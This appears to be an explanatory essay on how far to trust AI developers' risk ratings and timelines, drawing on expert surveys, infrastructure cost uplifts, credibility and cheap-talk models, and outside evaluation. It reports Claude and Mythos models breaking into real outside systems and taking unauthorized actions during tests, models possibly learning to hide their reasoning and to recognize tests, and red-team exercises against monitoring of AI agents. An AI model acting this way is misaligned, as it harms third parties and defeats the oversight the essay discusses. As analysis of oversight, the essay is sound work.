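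Outside experts have also given probabilities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts saw one another's answers between rounds and could revise their own. Assuming that companies and governments took no additional precautions, they gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

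| Source | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Catastrophe from misalignment in its existing models | Not a fixed period | "Low" |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | More than 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | This century | About 3% |

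The experts' 21.5 percent can't be compared with Hubinger's figure, because the survey counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. A single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. The survey's risks also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 85 percent, and probably few of the experts believe it is that high. Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures summarize beliefs and that small changes in the definitions could move a risk above or below the 10 percent threshold.

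Hubinger and the tournament forecasters, whose estimate Saeri and colleagues cite, were considering the same event but disagree about how likely it is. The forecasters gave a lower figure for the whole century than Hubinger gave for a decade, although a longer period can't make the event less likely. On this comparison, Hubinger, who works inside the company, is more worried than the forecasters. However, they made their forecasts in 2022 and have since been shown to have greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

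Anthropic sounds more worried when it addresses investors. It told them that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026). This doesn't contradict "low", since a danger can be possible but unlikely. Anthropic also has a different incentive when it writes for investors, who can sue over a danger that a company left out of its filing but rarely over one that it exaggerated.

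### Problems that surfaced later

In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The correction changed the summary's description of the alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match a later section. Within seven weeks the company raised its rating to "low" because of incidents that had since come to light.

| Problem | Who found it |
|---|---|
| Claude models broke into outside organizations' systems during four sets of hacking tests | Anthropic |
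| Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in 9 of 43 test runs, affecting real people and organizations | UK AI Security Institute |
| Filters meant to block help with biological weapons didn't cover 133 million chats with contractors | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's survey summary counted a missing answer as a reassuring one | METR, from information that Anthropic supplied |

The earliest break-in, by Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026, before Anthropic rated that model as very low risk. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfigured test had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, found three break-ins. Anthropic found the January break-in in August, while collecting records to share with METR. It then searched 481 million records, using Claude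 to review the 9.2 million flagged by a preliminary scan, and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the UK institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In both sets of tests, the models ran without the protections against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so ordinary users would have been less likely to see this behavior.

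None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they don't prove that "very low" was wrong. They cast more doubt on the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards but had not noticed that the models were acting on them against real targets. Mowshowitz cites this failure to notice as an objection to the August report, which relies on the company noticing if its models behave badly.

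Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for some contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that Anthropic worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering the gap.

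The August report discloses other mistakes. Anthropic had let training rewards affect the reasoning that models write before they answer, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning. It had also run agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restricting them. Mowshowitz was slightly reassured, because he had expected mistakes at least this bad but hadn't expected Anthropic to reveal them. His reassurance assumes that Anthropic isn't leaving out its worst mistakes.

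OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model so far but also admits that the model is better at hiding, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). If Astra is better at concealing misbehavior, a good result on an alignment test is less reassuring.

### Has anyone shown a low-risk bias?

Outsiders can check for a bias toward low risk ratings without waiting for a catastrophe, by examining whether the evidence justifies the rating. METR's review of the February report is the best example. Anthropic stated a conclusion that its published evidence couldn't support, and the known weaknesses of the employee survey mostly made the results more reassuring. The coarse answer options hid moderate worries, the follow-ups could only lower the count of worried employees, and the one counting error was in the company's favor.

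That shows a bias in how Anthropic handled one piece of evidence. It doesn't show that the rating was too low, because METR reached the same rating by other means. In August, METR also agreed with the "low" rating for automated research. Its agreement is somewhat weaker evidence because Anthropic could have vetoed the February review, though it didn't ask for any redactions.

The way a developer's ratings change over time could provide another test for bias. If the ratings are unbiased, nobody should be able to predict which way new evidence will move them. Anthropic's misalignment and weapons ratings both got worse after it discovered problems, but this is only weak evidence that they started too low. Unbiased estimates of a rare danger should fall slightly in each month without problems and jump when something goes wrong, and on a scale with steps as large as "very low" and "low", only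 the jumps are visible. A long series of increases, however, would be hard to explain without bias.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment. This suggests that developers prefer to discuss familiar harms, though failing to mention a risk isn't the same as rating it low. The sample also leaves out several leading developers that weren't publicly traded, including Anthropic, which has published far more about misalignment than the companies in the sample seem to have.

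Some evidence suggests that developers don't understate their systems' risk. Anthropic raised its own risk rating, and OpenAI put Astra in its most serious category. OpenAI's rating is weaker evidence because it also serves as advertising for the model's skill. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that developers' overall ratings are biased toward low risk, but nobody has demonstrated this.

### Claims too vague to disprove

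Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that, even apart from bias, developers' safety claims are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra also argues that no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught a model to do well on those tests. If AI suddenly began to improve itself much faster, an assessment could be out of date within months.

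*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) likewise finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that some of its safety practices may undermine established methods of managing risk.

Cotra concludes that auditing the current claims would accomplish little. She wants developers and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence about what models do and how well safeguards work, and to publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work. Scientists with less to gain from fast progress could form their own views, and anyone could see whether an investigator had been too friendly to the company.

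Anthropic says it searched 481 million records for break-ins and found four, and nothing else as serious. Someone with access to the records could disprove this by finding a fifth. No single discovery could disprove the company's description of the risk as "low", because it never said how much risk counts as low.

Some existing claims are more precise than Cotra's argument suggests. One is Anthropic's threshold for research speed. Six weeks after making her argument, Cotra herself argued that the company had crossed that threshold. But outsiders still can't check the measurements because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study.

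Cotra accepts that some secrecy is unavoidable. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, it explained its methods but didn't publish its prompts or code. Cotra works for an organization that would carry out more of these investigations if companies took her advice, though the views are her own.

The main objection to publishing evidence is that it could help rivals, which was Anthropic's reason for the redactions. This is a good reason to withhold details of how a company speeds up its research, but a weaker one for withholding evidence of safety failures, since a rival gains little from learning that a filter was off for eleven months. It is harder to decide whether to publish details of monitoring still in use, because they could help someone evade it.

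## How much should a developer's estimate be discounted?

Readers who can't check a developer's estimate usually discount it for the developer's likely bias, which accounts for the developer's stake in the estimate without throwing away what the developer knows. Most people choose the size of the discount by feel, but governments that pay for roads and railways have a more systematic method.

### Uplifts for roads and railways

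The method is called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) illustrates it with a story from psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. One of them then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The expert had known this when making the first guess, but had been thinking only about the project at hand.

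To apply the method to a building project, an appraiser collects the cost overruns of similar completed projects and decides what chance of exceeding the budget is acceptable. The appraiser then uses those overruns to work out the uplift, the percentage to add to the promoter's cost estimate. Among 172 completed roads, for example, 80 percent overran by 32 percent or less, so adding 32 percent to the estimate for a new road leaves about a 20 percent chance of going over budget. Britain has required uplifts like these for large transport projects since 2004.

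| Acceptable chance of going over budget | Road: uplift | Road: a £100m estimate becomes | Rail: uplift | Rail: a £100m estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | £115m | 40% | £140m |
| 20% | 32% | £132m | 57% | £157m |
| 10% | 45% | £145m | 68% | £168m |

A ministry that funds hundreds of projects can accept a 50 percent chance that each will go over budget, because savings on some will pay for overruns on others. A city building a single tram line has no such savings to draw on, so it needs a larger margin. In 2004 the promoter of a second tram line in Edinburgh estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for surprises, bringing the total to about £320 million. Reviewers from the engineering firm Arup applied the rail uplifts and got £357 million for a 50 percent chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. They thought even these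 figures were probably low, because the plans were at an earlier stage than those in the reference class.

HM Treasury, the UK finance ministry, covers other kinds of project in its guidance *Optimism Bias*, which puts the burden of proof on the promoter. Appraisers start with the full uplift, which is the average past overrun at an early stage of planning. For equipment and development projects, a category that includes software and "leading edge" work, that means adding 200 percent to the cost and 54 percent to the duration. Appraisers may reduce the uplift only to the extent that the project has dealt with known causes of overruns, and someone independent should verify the evidence for this. In a worked example from HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations*, an unusual engineering project with an estimated cost of £100 million starts with an uplift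 of £66 million. Spending £10 million to eliminate a £30 million risk reduces the uplift to £36 million and the total, including that spending, from £166 million to £146 million.

### Did the forecasts improve?

British budgets became much more realistic after the change. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large transport projects that the government approved after 2003 with an earlier study of 50 public projects. The average overrun fell from 38 to 5 percent, and 62 percent of the newer projects stayed within budgets that were meant to be enough 50 percent of the time. Among 68 American projects whose planners had simulated the risks without a reference class, only 53 percent stayed within budgets that were meant to be enough 70 percent of the time.

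Overruns fell partly because budgets were raised, which shrinks overruns even if nobody forecasts more skilfully. Uplifts are meant to do this, but Flyvbjerg warns that builders tend to spend a reserve because it is there, which would push actual costs up towards the higher forecast. Park's figures suggest that builders didn't spend the whole reserve, because the median British project finished almost 5 percent under budget.

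The evidence has other weaknesses. Park's earlier group came from someone else's study, and the later one leaves out projects that the government cancelled, which may have been the worst. With only 39 projects, luck alone would produce a result at least as good as 62 percent about one time in ten. The American shortfall is so large that luck is an unlikely explanation. *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note*, a British government document, reports that costs rose only 7 percent on average after uplifts and other allowances, which is consistent with Park's study.

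Even if the uplifts did remove most of the average error, individual projects still varied widely. British projects in Park's sample finished anywhere from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a case study of a large signalling project, criticizes the method as inaccurate for that project. One large error doesn't refute a method meant to be right on average, but it matters a lot to whoever is paying for the project.

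The size of the discount also depends on which projects go into the reference class. The original rail uplifts came from 46 projects, only three of them British. Oxford Global Projects (2020), in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, expanded the class to 355, and the uplift needed for an even chance of staying within budget fell from 40 to 19 percent. The road figure hardly changed. The consultancy endorses the method in the same document, but it holds Flyvbjerg's database and has an interest in its use. Actuaries have objected that huge allowances distort comparisons between projects, according to TransportXtra's *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017).

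Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about whether the method would work on people who deliberately misstate costs. Flyvbjerg expected it to help little, because promoters who want a false number will resist an accurate one unless they face penalties for misleading forecasts. Kahneman told Park it should still help if an independent agency does the checking, since the correction relies on past outcomes, not the promoter's honesty. Park's results favor Kahneman. But the Treasury can refuse to pay for a project whose promoter won't accept the uplift, and most readers of an AI developer's forecast have no such power.

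### Correcting a date

All the figures in the next few paragraphs are invented. Suppose a developer has often forecast abilities two years ahead, and they arrived 12 months late on average. Adding 12 months to its latest two-year forecast moves the date from January 2029 to January 2030. The past forecasts must have looked equally far ahead, because errors usually grow the further ahead a forecast looks, as they did in government budget forecasts.

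A developer with only a few past forecasts needs a different treatment, since its average error may be mostly luck. Insurers have the same problem with a customer who has a short history of claims. They blend the customer's record with that of similar customers, using a formula that *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a textbook chapter for actuaries, explains. For forecasts it becomes

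expected error = n/(n + k) × the developer's own average error + k/(n + k) × the average error of its reference class,

where n is the number of past forecasts and k measures how slowly the developer's own record earns trust. If n = 4, k = 4, the developer's average error is −12 months and the class average is −6, each gets half the weight. The expected error is −9 months, and January 2029 becomes October 2029.

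The value of k is the variance of a single developer's errors around its own average, divided by the variance of the true average errors across developers. If one developer's errors have a standard deviation of 12 months and the developers' true averages have a standard deviation of 6, then k = 144/36 = 4. If developers are more alike, with a standard deviation of 3 months between them, k rises to 16, and four forecasts raise the correction only from 6 months to 7.2.

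| Past forecasts (n), with k = 4 | Weight on the developer's own record | Months to add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6 |
| 1 | 20% | 7.2 |
| 4 | 50% | 9 |
| 16 | 80% | 10.8 |

The formula assumes that the misses are independent. Four forecasts that all depend on the same belief about how fast AI is improving may count as only two independent forecasts, which would reduce the correction to 8 months.

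Forecasts of abilities that haven't arrived yet should count too. An ability forecast for June 2026 that hasn't arrived by December is at least six months late. Suppose two abilities arrived 4 and 8 months late and a third is 15 months overdue. Leaving out the third gives an average delay of 6 months. Counting it as 15 gives 9, which is still too low because the third delay is still growing. Forecasts whose dates lie ahead also add a little information, since an ability forecast for December 2027 that hasn't arrived by December 2026 can't be more than a year early. Statisticians combine all these forecasts by finding the distribution of delays that best fits the whole record. They use the probability of the actual delay for an ability that has arrived, and the probability of a delay at least as long as the wait so far for one that hasn't.

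The hard part of discounting a real forecast is choosing the reference class. In October 2025, OpenAI set March 2028 as its date for an automated AI researcher, 29 months ahead. Computing projects seem a natural comparison. Oxford Global Projects found that the median delay among 1,318 of them worldwide was zero, which would leave the date unchanged. Among the 36 British ones, the median delay was 51 percent, which would move the date to June 2029. A skeptic and an enthusiast could each choose a defensible class and get the answer they wanted. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that finding a good class is harder for new technology.

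AI developers' own record doesn't yet show how much to discount their estimates either. Some forecasts about coding and superintelligence gave dates that were too early, while OpenAI's forecast about scientific discoveries was too cautious. Averaging these errors would give a small correction that was wrong for both kinds of forecast, so it is better to keep a separate record for each ability, even though each record will contain fewer forecasts.

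### Correcting a probability

Probabilities need a different correction, because multiplying them can give nonsense. Ten times 20 percent is 200 percent. The solution is to multiply the odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A stated risk of 1 percent has odds of 1 to 99. If the developer has understated the odds tenfold, the true odds are 10 to 99, and the probability is 10/109, or about 9 percent. For a stated probability p and a factor f,

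corrected probability = fp / (1 − p + fp).

| Assumed factor | A stated 1% becomes | A stated 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the developer exaggerates the risk) | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 (no bias) | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 10 | 9% | 53% |
| 100 | 50% | 92% |

The corrected estimate depends almost entirely on how much the developer is assumed to understate the odds, and past self-serving risk estimates give very different factors. German banks understated the odds of default by a factor of about 1.5 across all the loans they assessed with their own models, and by about 9 for the quarter they rated safest. NASA's managers estimated the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, but two were lost in 135 flights, which implies a factor of about 1,500. Applied to a developer's stated 1 percent, these factors would give 1.5, 8 and 94 percent. The shuttle's factor plainly doesn't carry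 over, because an estimate of 1 in 100,000 leaves far more room for error than an estimate of 1 in 100. But nothing in the record of AI shows which factor applies, or even that developers understate the risk.

A reader can still work out how large the factor would have to be to change a decision. The Treasury calls this a switching value and recommends calculating it where there is no data on past optimism. Suppose a regulator would block any model with more than a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the developer states 1 percent, the regulator should block the model only if the developer has understated the risk by a factor of more than 5. If the developer states 0.1 percent, the factor would have to exceed 50. People who can't agree on the factor may still agree that it is below 50, or that it could easily be above 5. A switching value can't be calculated for a rating such as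 "low" until the developer attaches a number to it.

### When the developer expects the discount

These corrections assume that the developer doesn't change its forecasts in response. Suppose readers routinely add nine months to a developer's dates. If the developer expects an ability in 36 months and says so, readers will expect it in 45. To be understood correctly, it has to announce 27, and if it wants readers to expect 30, it will announce 21. Readers who notice will start adding 15 months instead of nine, which gives the developer a reason to exaggerate further.

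Large companies seem to discount optimistic forecasts routinely. Rasmusen (1992) describes a survey of Fortune 500 firms in which 80 percent of respondents thought that revenue forecasts in investment proposals were overstated. Fifty-nine percent agreed that decision-makers generally consider forecasts optimistic and correct for it, while 20 percent disagreed. Forecasts evidently remained overstated despite these corrections.

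If forecasters can exaggerate without penalty, their precise estimates can become meaningless. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes this situation, which economists call cheap talk. It proves that a well-informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the reader's can credibly reveal only a range that contains the truth. The closer their interests, the more the reader can learn.

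Suppose a developer knows when an ability will arrive, while investors know only that any time in the next 24 months is equally likely. The developer wants investors to expect the ability three months earlier than it will arrive. If investors believed exact dates, a developer with 15 months to go would announce 12, so exact dates can't remain credible. Two vaguer announcements can. If the developer says "within 18 months", investors expect the ability in nine months on average, and if it says "later than that", they expect it in 21. A developer with exactly 18 months to go wants investors to expect 15, which is equally far from 9 and 21, so it has no preference between the announcements. It prefers the first if it has less time to go and the second if it has more, so it has no reason to make the false one.

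The number of credible ranges falls as the conflict of interest grows. The formula in Wolitzky's lecture *Cheap Talk* (2024) would allow three ranges if the developer wanted investors to be wrong by only one month. If it wanted them to be wrong by six months or more, they could learn nothing from any announcement. Developers often prefer phrases like "within a couple of years" to exact dates, as the theory would predict, though honest uncertainty also makes people vague.

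In practice, something usually deters exaggeration. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a deterrent that grows with the size of the lie, such as a possible fine, the work of faking figures or a dislike of lying. Nearly every sender still exaggerates, but only to a point, and readers who understand the situation aren't systematically fooled. The stronger the deterrent, the smaller the exaggeration. Senders near the top of the scale all make the same claim, the highest available. On a short scale of verbal risk ratings, many systems with different levels of risk could therefore share the most reassuring rating, and readers couldn't tell them apart by applying a discount.

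The incentive to exaggerate remains even when readers discount by the right amount. Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) models managers who raise this year's profit at the expense of next year's, for instance by skimping on service to clients. Investors can't see this but expect it, and subtract the right amount. The managers do it anyway, because investors would subtract the same amount from an honest company's profit and undervalue it. Stein compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by behaving badly even though everyone would be better off if all behaved well.

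In Stein's model, the most that a manager will give up next year for an extra dollar of profit this year is

(1 + r)/(1 − s) × (1 + sa/r),

where r is the return investors require, s is the share of the manager's stock that the manager will sell at this year's price, and a is how much investors raise their forecast of each future year's profit for each extra dollar now. With r at 10 percent, a manager who won't sell any stock gives up at most $1.10, which is the efficient amount. If the manager will sell a tenth of the stock and a is 0.5, the figure rises to $1.83. The company wastes up to 73 cents to produce a dollar of profit that deceives nobody. An AI developer could do similar damage by rushing out a demonstration to support an early date that investors already discount.

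Forecasters who expect a discount may exaggerate more to offset it. If past forecasters expected one, the measured bias already includes that extra exaggeration. If the discount is new and public, the old record will understate the bias from then on, and readers will need to measure it again. Park mentions the same worry about planners who know that someone will adjust their figures. The small average overrun after 2003 suggests that British planners didn't exaggerate enough to cancel the uplifts. The Treasury's demand for independent evidence before it reduces an uplift may have helped.

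### Shift, widen or trust

Shifting an estimate in one direction makes sense only if past errors mostly ran one way, or if the forecaster clearly gains from erring one way and comparable forecasters have tended to err that way. A developer's timeline for investors comes closest to meeting the second condition. Its timeline for lawmakers doesn't meet it, because the company could gain from either an early date or a late one. In that case, a reader should keep the estimate but widen the range around it.

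A wider range is also the better correction when a typical forecast is accurate but a few are disastrously wrong. Across 5,303 computing projects, Oxford Global Projects found a median cost overrun of zero and a mean of 42 percent. Adding 42 percent to every budget would make most of them far too large, but adding nothing would make no allowance for the few very large overruns. Earlier estimates can also need a wider range without a larger correction to the median. For railways, the consultancy found a median overrun of 19 percent at all three planning stages it examined, but an 80 percent chance of staying within budget required adding 121 percent at the earliest stage and 60 percent at the last.

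Many estimates need both corrections. In the invented example, the shift moved the estimate from January 2029 to October 2029. If the developer's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 months, an 80 percent range extends about 15 months either way, from July 2028 to January 2031. This range is a little too narrow, because the nine-month shift is also uncertain.

Readers should then choose a date within that range according to how much a mistake would harm them, as a ministry does when it picks an uplift. An investor who would be ruined by a long wait should plan for January 2031. A regulator who needs safeguards in place before the ability arrives should plan for July 2028, six months before the developer's own date. A reader can therefore believe that developers forecast too early and still have good reason to prepare sooner than the developers advise.

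Some estimates deserve a smaller discount, or none:

- **Estimates that go against the author's interest.** Wolitzky notes that a sender who is known to exaggerate upward can credibly "confess" to the lowest value. If a developer tells investors that an ability will take three years longer than planned, they have little reason to suspect exaggeration. The same announcement to lawmakers who are considering urgent rules would be less convincing.
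- **Estimates from authors with a better record than their peers.** Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift only on evidence that a project's managers estimate costs significantly better than those in the reference class did. A developer's assurance that its methods have improved wouldn't be enough.
- **Estimates that rest on facts the author can see and has little room to distort.** A developer's forecast for the next three months draws on what it knows about its unreleased models much more than its forecast for 2030 does.

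Ignoring developers altogether would avoid their bias but also discard what they know. Suppose an outside forecaster expects an ability in October 2032, with a standard deviation of 24 months, and the developer's forecast, after correction for bias, is October 2029, with a standard deviation of 12 months. If their errors are independent, each forecast should be weighted in proportion to the inverse of its variance, which gives the developer 80 percent and the outsider 20. The combined forecast is May 2030, with a standard deviation of just under 11 months, compared with 24 for the outsider's forecast alone. If the outsider had relied on the developer's claims, as outside budget forecasters often rely on governments' claims, the two forecasts would share some errors and combining them would help less.

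## What outside checks could discipline developers' estimates?

A reader who discounts a developer's estimate has to guess how biased it is, because nobody routinely scores developers' forecasts or inspects all the evidence behind their risk ratings. Outside checks could replace some of that guesswork with facts. How well a check works depends on what the checker compares the claim with, who pays the checker, who decides what the public may read, and what happens to the developer if the claim is wrong. Gujarat's old pollution audits had a clear legal limit to check against, but the factories chose and paid the auditors, and the results were badly wrong.

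### Keeping score of forecasts

Developers mostly announce their forecast dates in interviews and essays, usually without a probability, and sometimes judge the outcome themselves, as OpenAI did with its research intern forecast. A public register would fix much of this with little effort. Each developer would file every forecast with a probability, a deadline and an outside judge, and publish a yearly evaluation of its misses. The law already requires Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) to publish such an evaluation.

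The register would need interim milestones, since a forecast of AGI by 2028 can't be scored for years. Suppose a developer gives each of ten milestones for the coming year a 70 percent chance, an outside forecaster gives each 40 percent, and four of them happen. If the milestones are independent, that result is about seven times as likely under the outsider's estimates as under the developer's. If Anthropic's 2027 forecast turned out wrong, that would favor Ryan Greenblatt's lower estimate by a factor of only about two. Real milestones tend to succeed or fail together, so ten of them would provide less evidence than this calculation suggests, but still more than one distant date.

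Someone other than the developer should write the forecast questions, because a developer could pick easy milestones or ones it can reach just by moving staff onto them. Scoring would also be harder than it is for the OBR, which forecasts the same few quantities every year and can't hide how much the government borrowed. A developer can keep its best model secret, and a test that was hard in one year may be useless two years later.

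The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must estimate when they expect to build a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and developers must justify it. It goes to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary of the document that contains it. Publishing old estimates once their dates had passed would let outsiders score them against what happened, without revealing developers' current plans.

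### A second date beside the first

American pension plans must now report a standard measure of their debt beside their own, and a regulator could similarly require developers to publish a date calculated by formula beside their own timelines. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tests in February 2026. If horizons double every 135 days, as they did in 2025, they will reach a month of work (160 hours) around the middle of 2027. At the long-run rate of 210 days, they will get there in spring 2028. A developer's optimism couldn't change this date, but whoever chose the doubling time could. The starting value is also very uncertain. The pension measure has neither problem because it uses bond yields, which are set in a huge market.

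An expert panel could supply the date instead. Several groups already collect such forecasts, including the Forecasting Research Institute through its panel and Sage through its yearly survey. Panels like these have less to gain from an early date, and they can publish what they like. But outside forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics, so a panel's date is better treated as a second opinion than as the correct answer. There is also no requirement for developers or regulators to use anyone's date for AGI, whereas Chile's government has to use its experts' copper price when it sets its budget.

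Prediction markets let people bet on an outcome, and the price serves as a rough probability. Exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket have offered contracts on AI, many of them about events only weeks or months away, such as which company will lead a ranking of models. These are of little help to someone asking about 2030, and long-dated contracts have two weaknesses:

- **Waiting lowers the price.** If money could earn 5 percent a year elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 in ten years is worth only 61 cents even if the event is certain. A trader who thinks the event is 80 percent likely would pay about 49 cents. Unless the exchange pays interest, a reader could mistake that for a 49 percent chance.
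- **Thin trading makes the price easy to move.** If $20,000 of orders can shift a price by ten points, a company trying to raise billions could buy a favorable forecast very cheaply. Other traders would profit by correcting it, but only if enough of them were paying attention.

Markets also can't check developers' estimates of the worst risks. Nobody can collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone, so the price of such a contract would be almost useless as an estimate of the probability.

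### What evaluators get to see

Outcomes can rarely settle a risk estimate, so the checker has to examine the evidence behind it, most of which is inside the company.

Developers have usually let outsiders test only a finished model, shortly before release. *Anthropic та OpenAI хочуть впровадити оцінювачів безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of reporting by TechCrunch, says that evaluators now want to read the logs behind a company's test results. They also want to compare saved versions of a model from different stages of training to find out when a worrying behavior began. A researcher at the evaluator Apollo Research pointed out that the public has to trust the companies even on whether a model ever tried to undermine its own safety training. Models have also become better at recognizing tests, so good behavior in a final test is less reassuring.

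METR has come closest to this kind of access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks from August 2026 studying how fast research was speeding up at Anthropic, using the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees had company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access" and says the aim is for evaluators to understand its systems about as well as the company does.

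The access revealed a small difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

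The difference matters because Anthropic's own threshold for this danger is a doubling. A figure just below a threshold invites the same suspicion as a euro government's forecast of a deficit just under 3 percent. In Anthropic's defense, it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and METR's own measurements varied widely. METR's main estimate of the acceleration in test scores was 1.9 times, but other reasonable methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. An outsider who had seen only the public sentence would not have known how close Anthropic's estimate was to the threshold.

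Evaluators can also attack a company's safeguards instead of reading about them. METR lists two such exercises from 2026. One of its employees spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company, and an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. The testers found several new vulnerabilities in each exercise. A separate team tested the space shuttle's software in a similar way, acting as a hostile customer. Both approaches produce failures to study without an accident. But the shuttle's testers worked on every new version of the software, while a three-week exercise can't cover changes the company makes afterward.

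Developers can also end an outside evaluator's access to their models. The UK AI Security Institute gets its money from the British government but depends on developers for models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September 2026. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies might withhold new models, which would be Anthropic's second refusal within a month. The institute's tests that summer had found one of Anthropic's models attacking real targets. Nothing shows that this finding caused the refusals, but a voluntary system lets a developer stop submitting models to an evaluator whose findings embarrass it.

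### Who decides what gets published

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies were seeking strict control until at least October 5, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by October 8.

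Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to sign off reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It removes secret details, and evaluators can say when the cuts were large. The terms have varied a good deal from one project to the next:

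| Project in 2026 | What the evaluator saw | The company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | An unpublished supplement and answers to questions | It could redact or veto the review, and did neither |
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Internal models, including their written reasoning, and other private evidence | Each company approved which private evidence METR could disclose |
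| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact private information, and removed most of the best evidence |
| Reports by evaluators new to Anthropic | Not announced | Anthropic must sign off |

A company's veto over publication can distort the public record even if the company never edits a review. Suppose evaluators write ten honest reviews, five of them harsh, and companies block three of the harsh ones. Readers will see seven reviews, only two of them harsh, and conclude that developers' risk claims are usually sound. One safeguard is to announce each review before anyone knows the result, so that readers can notice if one is never published. METR explains in an appendix that Anthropic allowed it to do this with its review of the February report. METR wants future agreements to drop the veto.

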